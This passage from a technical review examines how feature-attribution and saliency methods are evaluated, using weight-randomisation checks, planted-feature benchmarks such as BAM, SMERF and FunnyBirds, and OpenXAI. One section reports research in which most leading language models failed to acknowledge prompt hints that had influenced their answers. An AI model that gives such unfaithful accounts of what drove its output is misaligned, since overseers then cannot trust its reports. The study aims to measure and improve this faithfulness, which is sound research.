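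They also show that a faithful map should often stay partly the same. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still pick out the same parts of the image, and the most active signals tend to remain the most influential. By their formula, if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more after randomisation. In one network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong. Akhavan Rahnama treats this as another case of the blame problem, because a map may be right to stay the same if the model still works in much the same way.

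In a test that replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This reverses the order from the randomisation check. The reversal doesn't prove that the check was wrong, since AttributionLab showed that perturbation tests can also misrank methods, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is imperfect. But the argument about noise doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is enough to support their recommendation to use randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the explanation.

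*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two revised versions of the weight-randomisation test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) developed them further. The smooth version samples repeatedly to reduce the effect of noise. The efficient version randomises all the weights at once and measures whether the explanation becomes more complex, rather than how similar it is to the original.

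The efficient version closes the worst loophole, because a map that is already pure noise can hardly become more complex. It also leaves no learned lower layers in place. But the faulty method that reports the weights of f = 3x₁ + x₂ in the wrong order would do exactly as well as a correct one, because swapping the scores doesn't change their complexity.

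## Features planted in the training data

Planted features are a compromise between hand-built models, whose workings may be unrealistic, and ordinary trained models, whose correct attributions are unknown. Researchers add a signal that predicts the label to the training data, train a network normally and check whether attribution methods highlight the signal. Zhou and colleagues give an example of the real problem this test imitates. A cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its X-rays, and a general hospital doesn't. The centre's patients have cancer more often, so a network trained on images from both places could learn to predict cancer from the stamp.

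But the network might use the tumours instead, or both, so the blame problem arises here too. The benchmark's designers therefore have to establish that the model relies on the planted feature. They can arrange the data to guarantee this, measure it in the trained model, or simply assume it because the model is accurate.

### Dogs, birds and pasted objects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in their training data on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals. They concluded that it had learned to use the background, and defined the correct attribution map as one with all the attribution on the background.

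Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this dataset and found that it was accurate when given the background alone, the animal alone or both. The background is therefore enough for a correct answer, but the animal may be enough too. The network may then compute something like an OR of the two, in which case a map that also credits the animal isn't clearly wrong. Zhou and colleagues add that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows the dog's outline, so even a map that highlights only the background could come from a network that recognises that outline.

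The scores are also hard to interpret. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the correct map, and the other two scored below 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues then used a second standard, which weights the correct map by the method's own attribution for the background without an animal. On this standard, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and one of the two previous lowest scorers came first. The second standard mainly tests whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal, so an edge detector that ignored the network would probably do well on it.

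Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark called BAM by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene. One network learns to name the object and another learns to name the scene. A good attribution method should give the object's pixels more credit in the first network than in the second, so the test doesn't require specifying exact scores. To check that the networks differed as intended, Yang and Kim removed the scene or the object and measured accuracy, where chance is 10%.

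| Network | Object in scene | Scene only | Object on grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Among the methods that score pixels, GradCAM showed the largest difference between the two networks. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both.

In another BAM test, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every image of some scene classes. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%.

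Zhou and colleagues object that a network can always classify a scene without using the dog. They also argue that the removal checks are unreliable because they use off-distribution inputs. This second objection is serious for objects on plain grey, but less so for the bamboo forests, because a forest without a dog is an ordinary photograph, even though the training data contained no such images. The drop of 19 percentage points is therefore reasonable evidence that the network used the dog.

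However, it doesn't support a fine scale of importance. Yang and Kim expected the dog to matter less as more classes contained it, but the drop stayed between 14 and 21 points when one to six classes had dogs and was at most 2 points when seven or more did.

### Label reassignment

Zhou and colleagues propose a way to guarantee reliance. They weaken every other feature so that a network can't be accurate without the planted one. With two classes, the procedure is as follows:

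1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Add a mark that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on positive images only.
3. Train a network on the result and measure its accuracy on new images prepared in the same way.

A classifier that ignores the mark can at best work out the original label. If it predicts that label, it is right with probability r. If it predicts the opposite, it is right with probability 1 − r. Therefore:

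accuracy without the mark ≤ max(r, 1 − r)

If r = 0.8, a network with 95% accuracy must be using the mark, because no other feature could raise its accuracy above 80%. If r = 0.5, the original image doesn't help predict the new label, so the limit is 50%. A classifier could exceed the limit by luck on a small test set, but the chance falls quickly as the test set grows. With 200 test images, a classifier that guesses has less than one chance in 10⁴⁰ of reaching 95%.

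The evaluator must then decide where the attribution should fall. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could recognise a negative image by the missing watermark at the top, so a map that highlights the empty top edge may be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every area that any of the marks could change, in either class, and call this the joint effective region. The dog-and-bird test and BAM don't account for the fact that a missing feature can be evidence.

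Zhou and colleagues say that features outside this region cannot contribute to the high accuracy, but suppressor variables can. For example, one of their marks dims the centre of the picture, and a network might compare the centre with the edges to tell a dimmed photo from a naturally dark one. A faithful map would then highlight the edges and score lower as a result. Label reassignment guarantees that the network uses the region, but the network may also use features outside it.

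### Results for images and text

Zhou and colleagues tested five methods on photographs of similar-looking bird species. They used five kinds of mark: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of altered colour, a stripe of noise and a watermark. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and scored the maps for the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy.

Nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the joint effective region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. These averages imply that a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside. That is a real signal, but someone who didn't know about the mark might miss it.

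The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. As a network became more accurate during training, it had to rely more on the planted mark, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks consistently showed this increase. SHAP also did better on larger watermarks, which is a drawback because users most need help with marks they can't easily see.

When r is above 0.5, the network may use both the mark and the bird, so no single share of attribution is correct. Zhou and colleagues set a minimum by calculating Shapley values with the network's accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect classifier, the marked region should receive at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70% if r = 0.8. Many maps fell outside the permitted range.

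This standard is less convincing than the test with r = 0.5. It divides up accuracy measured across a dataset, while a saliency map explains one output. It also credits features for correlating with the label, as conditional Shapley values do. If r = 0.8 and a network used only the mark, the formula would still give 18% of the credit to the rest of the image.

For text, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. The network's attention weights determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the review. Only 8.6% of the total weight was on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

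In a variant, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. One trained network focused its attention almost entirely on those articles, but across 11 training runs they received an average of 16% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. This is good evidence against reading attention weights as attributions. Low attention on the articles doesn't show that the network ignored them, because this kind of network passes information between words before it applies attention, so the weight on "beer" may partly reflect the "the" before it.

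Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, did better. In the simpler test, nearly all of them selected articles almost perfectly. When half the articles were irrelevant, they also selected some of the irrelevant ones, especially if trained by reinforcement learning.

These results date from 2021. The image tests used one convolutional architecture and mostly default settings, and the text tests used small recurrent networks, so the results don't show how well current methods work on current models. The recommendation that still applies is to test the chosen method first, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it.

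Even a successful test involves an easier task than most users face. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that the dog-and-bird test assumed the planted signal was known in advance, and reports that identifying an unknown signal is harder.

### Planted words

Randomising all the labels gives a strong guarantee, but leaves the network nothing to learn except the mark. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) kept most of the original task. They enlarged three collections of film reviews and online comments by 20% each, adding copies of existing texts with special tokens inserted. The tokens alone determined the copies' labels, so networks trained on the mixture had to learn both the ordinary task and the shortcut.

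They checked whether the networks relied on the shortcut by using a test set in which every text contained it. Networks trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate. This test works like label reassignment with r = 0.5, because the rest of the text doesn't predict the label.

The table shows results for an LSTM (an older recurrent network) and BERT (a transformer) on short film reviews. Each figure is the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked tokens. In the one-token shortcut, a single token gives the label. In the two-token shortcut shown here, that token gives the label only if a second, "context" token is also present.

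| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

No single ranking of the methods held for both networks, and small changes in settings also mattered. Averaging the components of each token's gradient, instead of taking the gradient's length, cut the score on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.29 to 0.71 on the one-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

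The checks show that the networks rely on the shortcut, but not that they rely on both of its tokens. Every text in the two-token test set contains the context token, so a network that ignored it would still score 100%. The training data included texts with only one of the tokens and an unchanged label to discourage this, but neither check confirms that the networks learned to require both tokens. The gradient's score of 0.50 on the LSTM might therefore mean that the method was wrong, or that it correctly identified the only token the network used.

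### Rules that combine several objects

SMERF, a benchmark by Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tests whether attribution methods can handle more complex reasoning. Its images are black squares with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The letter can also be missing, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues used seven rules to label them. Two simple rules depend on one object, such as whether the large box is present. Five complex rules depend on several. One of these works as follows:

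- If both boxes are present, the label is 1.
- If only the large box is present, the label is 0.
- If the large box is missing, the letter decides: A means 0 and B means 1.

In SMERF, Kim and colleagues measured what each network relies on by testing it on new images of every combination of objects that the rule covers. They confirmed that each network gave the right labels. Because some combinations differ by only one object, the test shows which objects change the prediction. The new images resemble the training data, so the measurement avoids off-distribution inputs.

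A method succeeded on an image if more than half its attribution fell on the relevant objects. With the simple rules, most methods averaged above half, but the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did not. With the complex rules, most averaged below half. Adding irrelevant objects also drew attribution away from the relevant ones, even when the rule stayed the same. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell well below half on its worst combination, even with the simple rules.

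Knowing the whole rule still doesn't determine the correct map. For an image with the large box and a letter but no small box, SMERF's answer under the rule above marks only the large box as important. But the missing small box matters just as much, because adding it would change the label from 0 to 1. Whichever map is treated as correct, integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so its maps gave users little help in telling the rules apart.

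### Shapes and time series

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, planted shapes in images to test class activation maps, the family of methods that includes GradCAM. Their networks classified filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes used the same backgrounds, and the networks were about 99% accurate. The researchers write that one can "reasonably assume" that the networks use the whole shape, which is the area marked as correct.

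The backgrounds don't predict the class, so a network that ignored the shapes would be right about one time in six. A network with 99% accuracy must therefore rely on the shape, unless the process of adding it left other clues. But the accuracy doesn't show which pixels of the shape the network uses, so any claim about those is an assumption. The corners might be enough to tell a filled square from a filled circle.

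Domeniconi and colleagues score each map by its cosine similarity to the whole shape, with 1 for a perfect match. This penalises a map for showing that the network uses only part of the shape. If the network uses only a quarter of it, a map that highlights just that quarter could be exactly right but would score 0.5. A blob that covers the whole shape and three times as much background would get the same score, though it could be badly wrong.

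The assumption also affects their main conclusion, because they use these similarity scores to choose between measures of explanation quality. Their own measure, ARCC, agreed best with the scores. It combines a deletion test with measures of stability and compactness, and rewarding compact maps probably helps it match the scores on a dataset that deliberately includes very small shapes.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents software for building similar tests with time series. The software adds a pattern, such as a pulse, to background noise and records the time window that contains it. Researchers then train their own classifier and measure how much attribution falls in the window. If the classifier is highly accurate, they assume it relies on the pattern. Baer warns that this assumption can fail if the data generation process leaves other differences between the classes.

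In the paper's example, one class has a pulse that rises above the noise, the other has a wave that goes up and down, and the software then normalises the data. If it normalises each series separately, subtracting the average pushes the background down in the pulse class but hardly moves it in the wave class. A classifier could then identify the class from points outside the window, and an attribution that faithfully highlighted those points would be marked wrong.

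Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure reliance instead, by extending their part-removal test to time series. They turn a bird's outline into a series by recording its distance from a central point, then repeat this after removing a part such as a wing. The test works even for an inaccurate model such as theirs, which had an F1 score of only 0.63. However, removing the wing may also shift later parts of the series in time, so the change in the model's output may not be due to the wing alone.

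For tabular data, the test lowers one feature by 1% of its range and records the change in output. The small step avoids unrealistic inputs, but the result is close to a measurement of the gradient, so the test favours gradient methods by definition.

### Hints in prompts

Researchers can also plant information in a language model's prompt and ask the model whether it used that information. The explanation is then the model's own statement instead of a set of scores, but researchers still need to establish whether the model relied on the information. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) added hints, such as a user's suggested answer, to factual questions and asked models to name any information their answers depended on.

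To measure reliance for each answer, they asked the question four more times without the hint. A hint counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint but at most once in the four trials without it. It counted as non-influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer with the hint, or gave it at least three times without the hint. They left out the cases in between.

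In tests with user suggestions, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged only 1 to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. No model scored above 0.66 for balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions.

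Zhou, Sang and colleagues then used the measured labels to train smaller models to make accurate statements. The balanced accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Part of this gain could come from detecting whether the answer matches the suggestion, which is easy. But the score also rose from 0.49 to 0.77 when they counted only answers that matched the suggestion.

Measuring each case avoids assuming that a model used a hint in a given case because it often follows hints. The labels are still uncertain when the model's answer varies between trials. If it would give the suggested answer half the time without the hint, four trials have a 31% chance of meeting the limit for "influential" and the same chance for "non-influential".

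Redundancy is also a problem when a model already knows the answer that the hint gives. Zhou, Sang and colleagues therefore use "non-influential" to mean no measured change in the answer, and say that the model may still have relied on the hint internally.

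## Several properties measured on one synthetic dataset

Most tests with planted features check only whether an attribution falls in the right place. If designers can also remove any part of an image and see how the network responds, they can test several properties of an explanation on one dataset. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) did this in *FunnyBirds*, using computer-drawn images of 50 invented bird species.

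### Birds with removable parts

Every bird has the same body and five removable parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. There are 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which gives 2,592 combinations. The 50 species are a random sample of these. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint and lighting and have random objects in the background. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

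The designers also removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, from the birds in half the training images. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so its training label gives equal probability to every species that has the remaining parts. When a test later removes a beak, the resulting image resembles the training images, which isn't true of a photograph with blackened pixels.

This training also teaches the network that any single part is usually redundant, which affects the scores. A bird missing one part usually still fits only one species. Even for the tail, which has the most variants, the chance that another of the 50 species differs in the tail alone is only about 14%. A bird without a tail therefore usually has the same training label as the complete bird, and a well-trained network should predict the same species whichever single part is missing.

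### The six protocols

To compare different kinds of explanation, the benchmark first converts each one into scores for parts. For an attribution map, a part's importance is the sum of the scores of its pixels. A part counts as important if it receives more than a set share of the total attribution, and the benchmark chooses this threshold automatically to balance missed parts against irrelevant ones. Hesse and colleagues then apply six protocols:

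- **Controlled synthetic data check:** The important parts should include a set that is enough to identify the species.
- **Preservation check:** If only the important parts remain, the network should give the same answer.
- **Deletion check:** If the important parts are removed, the network should give a different answer.
- **Distractibility:** The explanation should not mark irrelevant things as important. A part or background object is irrelevant if removing it lowers the network's score for the species by less than 5%.
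- **Single deletion:** The parts' importance scores should have the same order as the drops in the network's score when each part is removed by itself.
- **Target sensitivity:** The explanation should change with the species it is meant to explain. The test picks two other species that each share two parts with the bird, with no overlap. Each pair of parts should get more credit when the explanation is for the species that shares it.

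The first four protocols measure completeness. Here that means an explanation covers everything relevant to the decision, not that its attributions add up to the right total. Single deletion measures faithfulness, which the benchmark calls correctness, and target sensitivity measures contrastivity. The overall score is the average of these three qualities.

For the data check, let P be the set of parts that the explanation marks as important, and let S₁, S₂, … be the minimal sufficient sets for the bird's species. Averaged over N images, the score is

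CSDC = (1/N) Σ maxᵢ |P ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|

For single deletion, let ρ be the rank correlation between the importance scores and the drops in the network's score. Then

SD = ½ + (1/2N) Σ ρ

A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives 0, and no correlation gives 0.5.

### One bird, two explanations

Suppose a bird has two minimal sufficient sets: {tail, wings} and {beak, feet}. The network gives its species a score of 20. Two explanations divide the credit differently, and a part needs more than 20% to count as important.

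| Part | Explanation A | Explanation B | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 40% | 15% | 5 |
| Wings | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Beak | 15% | 40% | 4 |
| Feet | 10% | 30% | 2 |
| Eyes | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |

Explanation A marks the tail and wings as important, and B marks the beak and feet. Each covers one sufficient set completely, so both score 2/2 = 1 on the data check.

Single deletion gives the two explanations different scores. With five parts and no ties, ρ = 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between a part's two ranks. Explanation A only swaps the ranks of the wings and the beak, so Σd² = 2, ρ = 0.9 and the score is 0.95. For B, Σd² = 10, ρ = 0.5 and the score is 0.75.

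The data check accepts either set because its ground truth comes from the data. An accurate network must use at least one sufficient set, but the check doesn't show which one. If this network used only the tail and wings, explanation B would be wrong but still get a perfect score. This is the opposite of the blame problem's usual effect, which is to make a faithful explanation look wrong.

The preservation and deletion checks both query the network, but they respond differently to redundancy. Suppose the network recognises the bird if either pair is complete and names another species otherwise.

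| Parts marked as important | Data check | Preservation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail and wings | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Tail and beak | ½ | Fail | Pass |
| Tail, wings, beak and feet | 1 | Pass | Pass |

Marking one pair fails the deletion check because the other pair is still there. Only the explanation with all four parts passes every check. It also does well on distractibility, since removing any one part lowers the score by more than 1, which is 5% of 20. But if the two pairs were perfect substitutes, removing one part would change nothing, as with the inputs to an OR. Distractibility would then count all four parts as irrelevant and penalise the explanation for including them. Single deletion would give no order to compare, or an order determined by tiny accidental differences.

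Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes the network processes each part separately, which may not be true. They argue that it isn't yet sensible to test combinations, because most explanations give each feature its own score. This argument is not conclusive, because Shapley values also give each feature one score but take every combination into account.

### Results for 24 combinations

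Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The table shows four methods on two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Each cell gives the single-deletion score and then the overall score. RISE repeatedly covers random regions of the image and assigns higher importance to regions that tend to be uncovered when the network's output is high.

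| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.82 |
| GradCAM | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.57 |

Correctness was weak throughout. Explanations often identified the parts that mattered but didn't rank them correctly. The best single-deletion score, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Integrated gradients had completeness scores of 0.86 to 0.95, but on ResNet-50 its correlation with the true order was 0.18.

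Hesse and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the methods may be bad at conveying relative importance, or one score per region may be too simple a description of the network. A third possible reason is that if a network has learned to name the same species whichever part is missing, the training labels do little to determine the order of the small drops that remain in its output. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, comes closer to treating parts separately, and it had the best overall score, 0.90.

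The ranking of the methods depended on the network. GradCAM's overall score was 0.08 higher than RISE's on VGG16 but 0.11 lower on the transformer. When Hesse and colleagues retrained networks with new random seeds, the overall scores they checked changed by at most 0.039, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

They also doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods, and their results support this. LIME scored only 0.29 to 0.30 overall, although its completeness was 0.86 to 0.91. The benchmark used a version of LIME that marks each pixel as important or unimportant, so single deletion and target sensitivity were undefined and counted as zero. LIME does produce scores (the coefficients of its linear model), so the low average reflects how the benchmark used the method. The average is still used, for example in *ConEx* (2026).

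### A bug and a choice of format

Apart from LIME's zeros, the lowest single-deletion score was 0.24, for ProtoPNet. This network compares regions of an image with learned examples called prototypes. Hesse and colleagues attributed the low score to the network's poor localisation and to similarities that made little sense to people. But *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) reports an error in the benchmark's published code. Fixing it raised ProtoPNet's single-deletion score from 0.24 to 0.75 and its target sensitivity from 0.46 to 0.56. By the benchmark's formula, its overall score rises from 0.48 to about 0.69, level with GradCAM on ResNet-50.

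They objected mainly to the conversion into part scores. The benchmark drew a box around each region that matched a prototype and gave the whole box the same score, even if it covered most of the bird. Opłatek and colleagues instead used the detailed similarity maps that the boxes were drawn from. With the corrected code, this raised the single deletion score from 0.75 to 0.83, above every score in the original study, but lowered the preservation check score from 0.91 to 0.84. The boxes had scored well on completeness partly because they marked too many parts as important. Both versions used the same network, so the differences come entirely from the format of the explanation.

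### Silhouettes, time series and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the part-removal approach to other kinds of data. They tested nine methods in total, but only five or six on each kind.

For silhouettes, they filled in the outline of each bird and discarded its colours. Some species then became identical, which left 47 classes. The time series were the bird outlines described in the previous section, with up to 1,251 time steps. In both cases, the ground truth came from removing a part of the original picture. The tables had three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depended on whether this sum exceeded 0.6:

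0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2)

Here the intervention lowered one feature by a single step.

The main measure, similarity, compares how the explanation and the ground truth distribute importance across features. It takes the smaller of the two shares for each feature and adds these up, so identical distributions score 1.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
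| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| T-SHAP, two versions | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE builds a set of rules around one input. No method came close to the ground truth on silhouettes or time series.

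The silhouette ranking depends on the measure. LIME came last on similarity but first on a measure of whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. On that second measure, where 0.5 is chance, LIME scored 0.932 and the three gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56. LIME and KernelSHAP used software that first separated the bird from its background, which helped them avoid the background but not choose between the bird's parts.

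Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude from RISE's result that perturbation methods are particularly well suited to time series. The experiment can't support this, because all the methods in that test perturb the input, including KernelSHAP, which was by far the worst. KernelSHAP treated every time step as a separate feature, which probably explains much of its failure.

The gradient scored almost perfectly on tables because the effect of such a small step is nearly proportional to the slope. Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2. Compared with values of zero, x₁ adds 0.5 to the sum above and x₂ adds about 0.08. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give these amounts. But the sine curve is almost flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₂ by one step reduces the sum about 60 times as much as lowering x₁. The benchmark's ground truth therefore assigns nearly all the credit to x₂, and integrated gradients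 would get a low score even though it correctly measures each feature's contribution relative to zero.

### Ground truth for an inaccurate model

The three models had F1 scores of 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that these differences don't limit the evaluation, because the ground truth doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

This is correct as a statement about the definition, because the change in output after a removal is a fact about the model whether its answer is right or wrong. The data check in FunnyBirds, however, has to leave out misclassified images, because a network that gets a bird wrong may not have used any sufficient set.

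Even an accurate ground truth can be a poor test of an explanation. If a model gives the same output for every bird, all its removal effects are zero, and there is nothing for an explanation to rank. If the model is almost constant, with effects of 0.001 and 0.003, similarity converts them to shares of 25% and 75%, so they count as much as large effects would. Low accuracy doesn't prove that a model is constant or nearly so, so a benchmark should also report the size of the effects.

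The results may not carry over to other models either. In the FunnyBirds experiments, two training runs of the vision transformer differed by one percentage point in accuracy, but the preservation score for integrated gradients differed by 0.11. Hesse and colleagues found that runs that differed in accuracy also tended to differ in explanation scores. Even when the ground truth is valid for each model, it may give little information about how a method would do on a better one.

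### Whether single removals favour removal-based methods

A method that removes the same parts in the same way as the benchmark has a built-in advantage. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) measured this advantage by using the change in output after each part's removal as the explanation. The table shows the rank correlations of this explanation and of RISE with the single-deletion ground truth in FunnyBirds.

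| Explanation | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the removal effect | 0.757 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| RISE | 0.115 | 0.452 | 0.576 |

The correlations below 1 probably arise because this explanation ignores whether the output rose or fell. If it included the signs, it would be identical to the ground truth.

The removal effect's advantage shrank when the benchmark instead filled in the parts from their surroundings or with background texture. Its average correlation was then 0.324, compared with 0.302 for RISE, 0.299 for KernelSHAP and 0.271 for integrated gradients. Some of the fall may be due to images unlike those the networks were trained on, but much of the original lead evidently came from using the same operation as the benchmark.

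Removal-based methods don't benefit equally from ground truth that is also based on removal. In a test on ordinary photographs, where the ground truth came from deleting one patch at a time, KernelSHAP made the same kind of deletion and scored 0.447. RISE also hides parts of the image but scored 0.179, below DeepLIFT (0.341) and integrated gradients (0.242). A baseline that matches the deletion doesn't always help either. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) deleted patches by setting them to zero. RISE did better with a baseline of zeros, but integrated gradients did better with uniform random values.

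Using single removals as the ground truth also affects the scores of methods that use the same parts. In another test by You, on photographs with labelled object parts, the ground truth was the effect of removing one part at a time. Removing each part in turn scored 0.477, while exact Shapley values for the same parts scored 0.433. The Shapley values had no sampling error, but they average a part's effect over all combinations of the other parts, whereas this ground truth measures it in only one.

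## Scoring explanations on real data without a known answer

Researchers don't know the correct attributions for a model trained on real data such as a bank's loan records or film reviews. They also can't regenerate such data with one feature removed, the way they can use the FunnyBirds drawing program to redraw a bird without its beak. They therefore score explanations against a substitute for the correct answer. Common substitutes are the coefficients of a simple model, the effect of adding noise to the input, the accuracy of a retrained model, and how well the highlighted features predict the model's output.

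### OpenXAI and the prediction gap

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from seven public datasets and one synthetic one. The smallest real dataset has medical records for 768 people, and the largest has financial records for 102,209 borrowers. The others cover loan applications, incomes, criminal defendants and heart disease. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They then used six attribution methods to explain the models' predictions on up to 1,000 test cases per dataset, and added random scores for comparison.

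For logistic regression, the benchmark treats the model's coefficients as the ground truth. It compares each explanation with these coefficients using measures such as rank correlation and the share of top features the two have in common.

A neural network has no such coefficients, so the benchmark also uses two measures that need only the model's output. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the k features with the highest attributions and leaves the rest alone. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the opposite:

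PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ has noise in the top k features

PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ has noise in all the other features

A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Agarwal and colleagues scaled the features from 0 to 1, used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and combined the results for all values of k.

Consider the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ and an applicant with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. Noise of this size moves a feature by 0.08 on average. With k = 1, an explanation that ranks x₁ first, the feature with the steeper slope, has a PGI of 0.16 and a PGU of 0.08. One that ranks x₂ first has a PGI of 0.08 and a PGU of 0.16. But compared with a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes only 0.2 to the output and x₂ contributes 0.9, so gradient times input and Shapley values rank x₂ first. Both rankings describe the model correctly, but PGI is higher for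 the one based on slopes.

The coefficients are also slopes, so both standards of faithfulness favor methods that measure slopes. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the coefficients of the logistic regression. LIME, which Agarwal and colleagues set to sample close to the input, had a correlation of 0.946. Gradient times input and SHAP both had 0.291.

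Agarwal and colleagues say such findings can help identify the limitations of explanation methods, but the perfect scores follow from the arithmetic, because each feature's slope in a logistic regression is its coefficient multiplied by a number that is the same for all features. Integrated gradients scored perfectly only because the benchmark left out the last step of the method's formula, which multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. With that step and a baseline of zero, it would rank the features the same way gradient times input does, and its rank correlation would fall from 1.000 to 0.291.

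### How the rankings change

The table shows PGI for the neural networks on three of the datasets. Integrated gradients is again the version without the final multiplication.

| Method | German Credit | HELOC | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.230 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.233 |
| LIME | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.230 |
| Gradient times input | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.071 |
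| SHAP | 0.063 | 0.044 | 0.068 |
| Random scores | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.069 |

On HELOC and Adult Income, SHAP did about as well as random scores. On German Credit, SHAP did better than the gradient, and gradient times input did best. That lead is only about twice the standard error of 0.004, and the network classified only 61.5% of the test applicants correctly, so this reversal is less certain than the large gaps on Adult Income.

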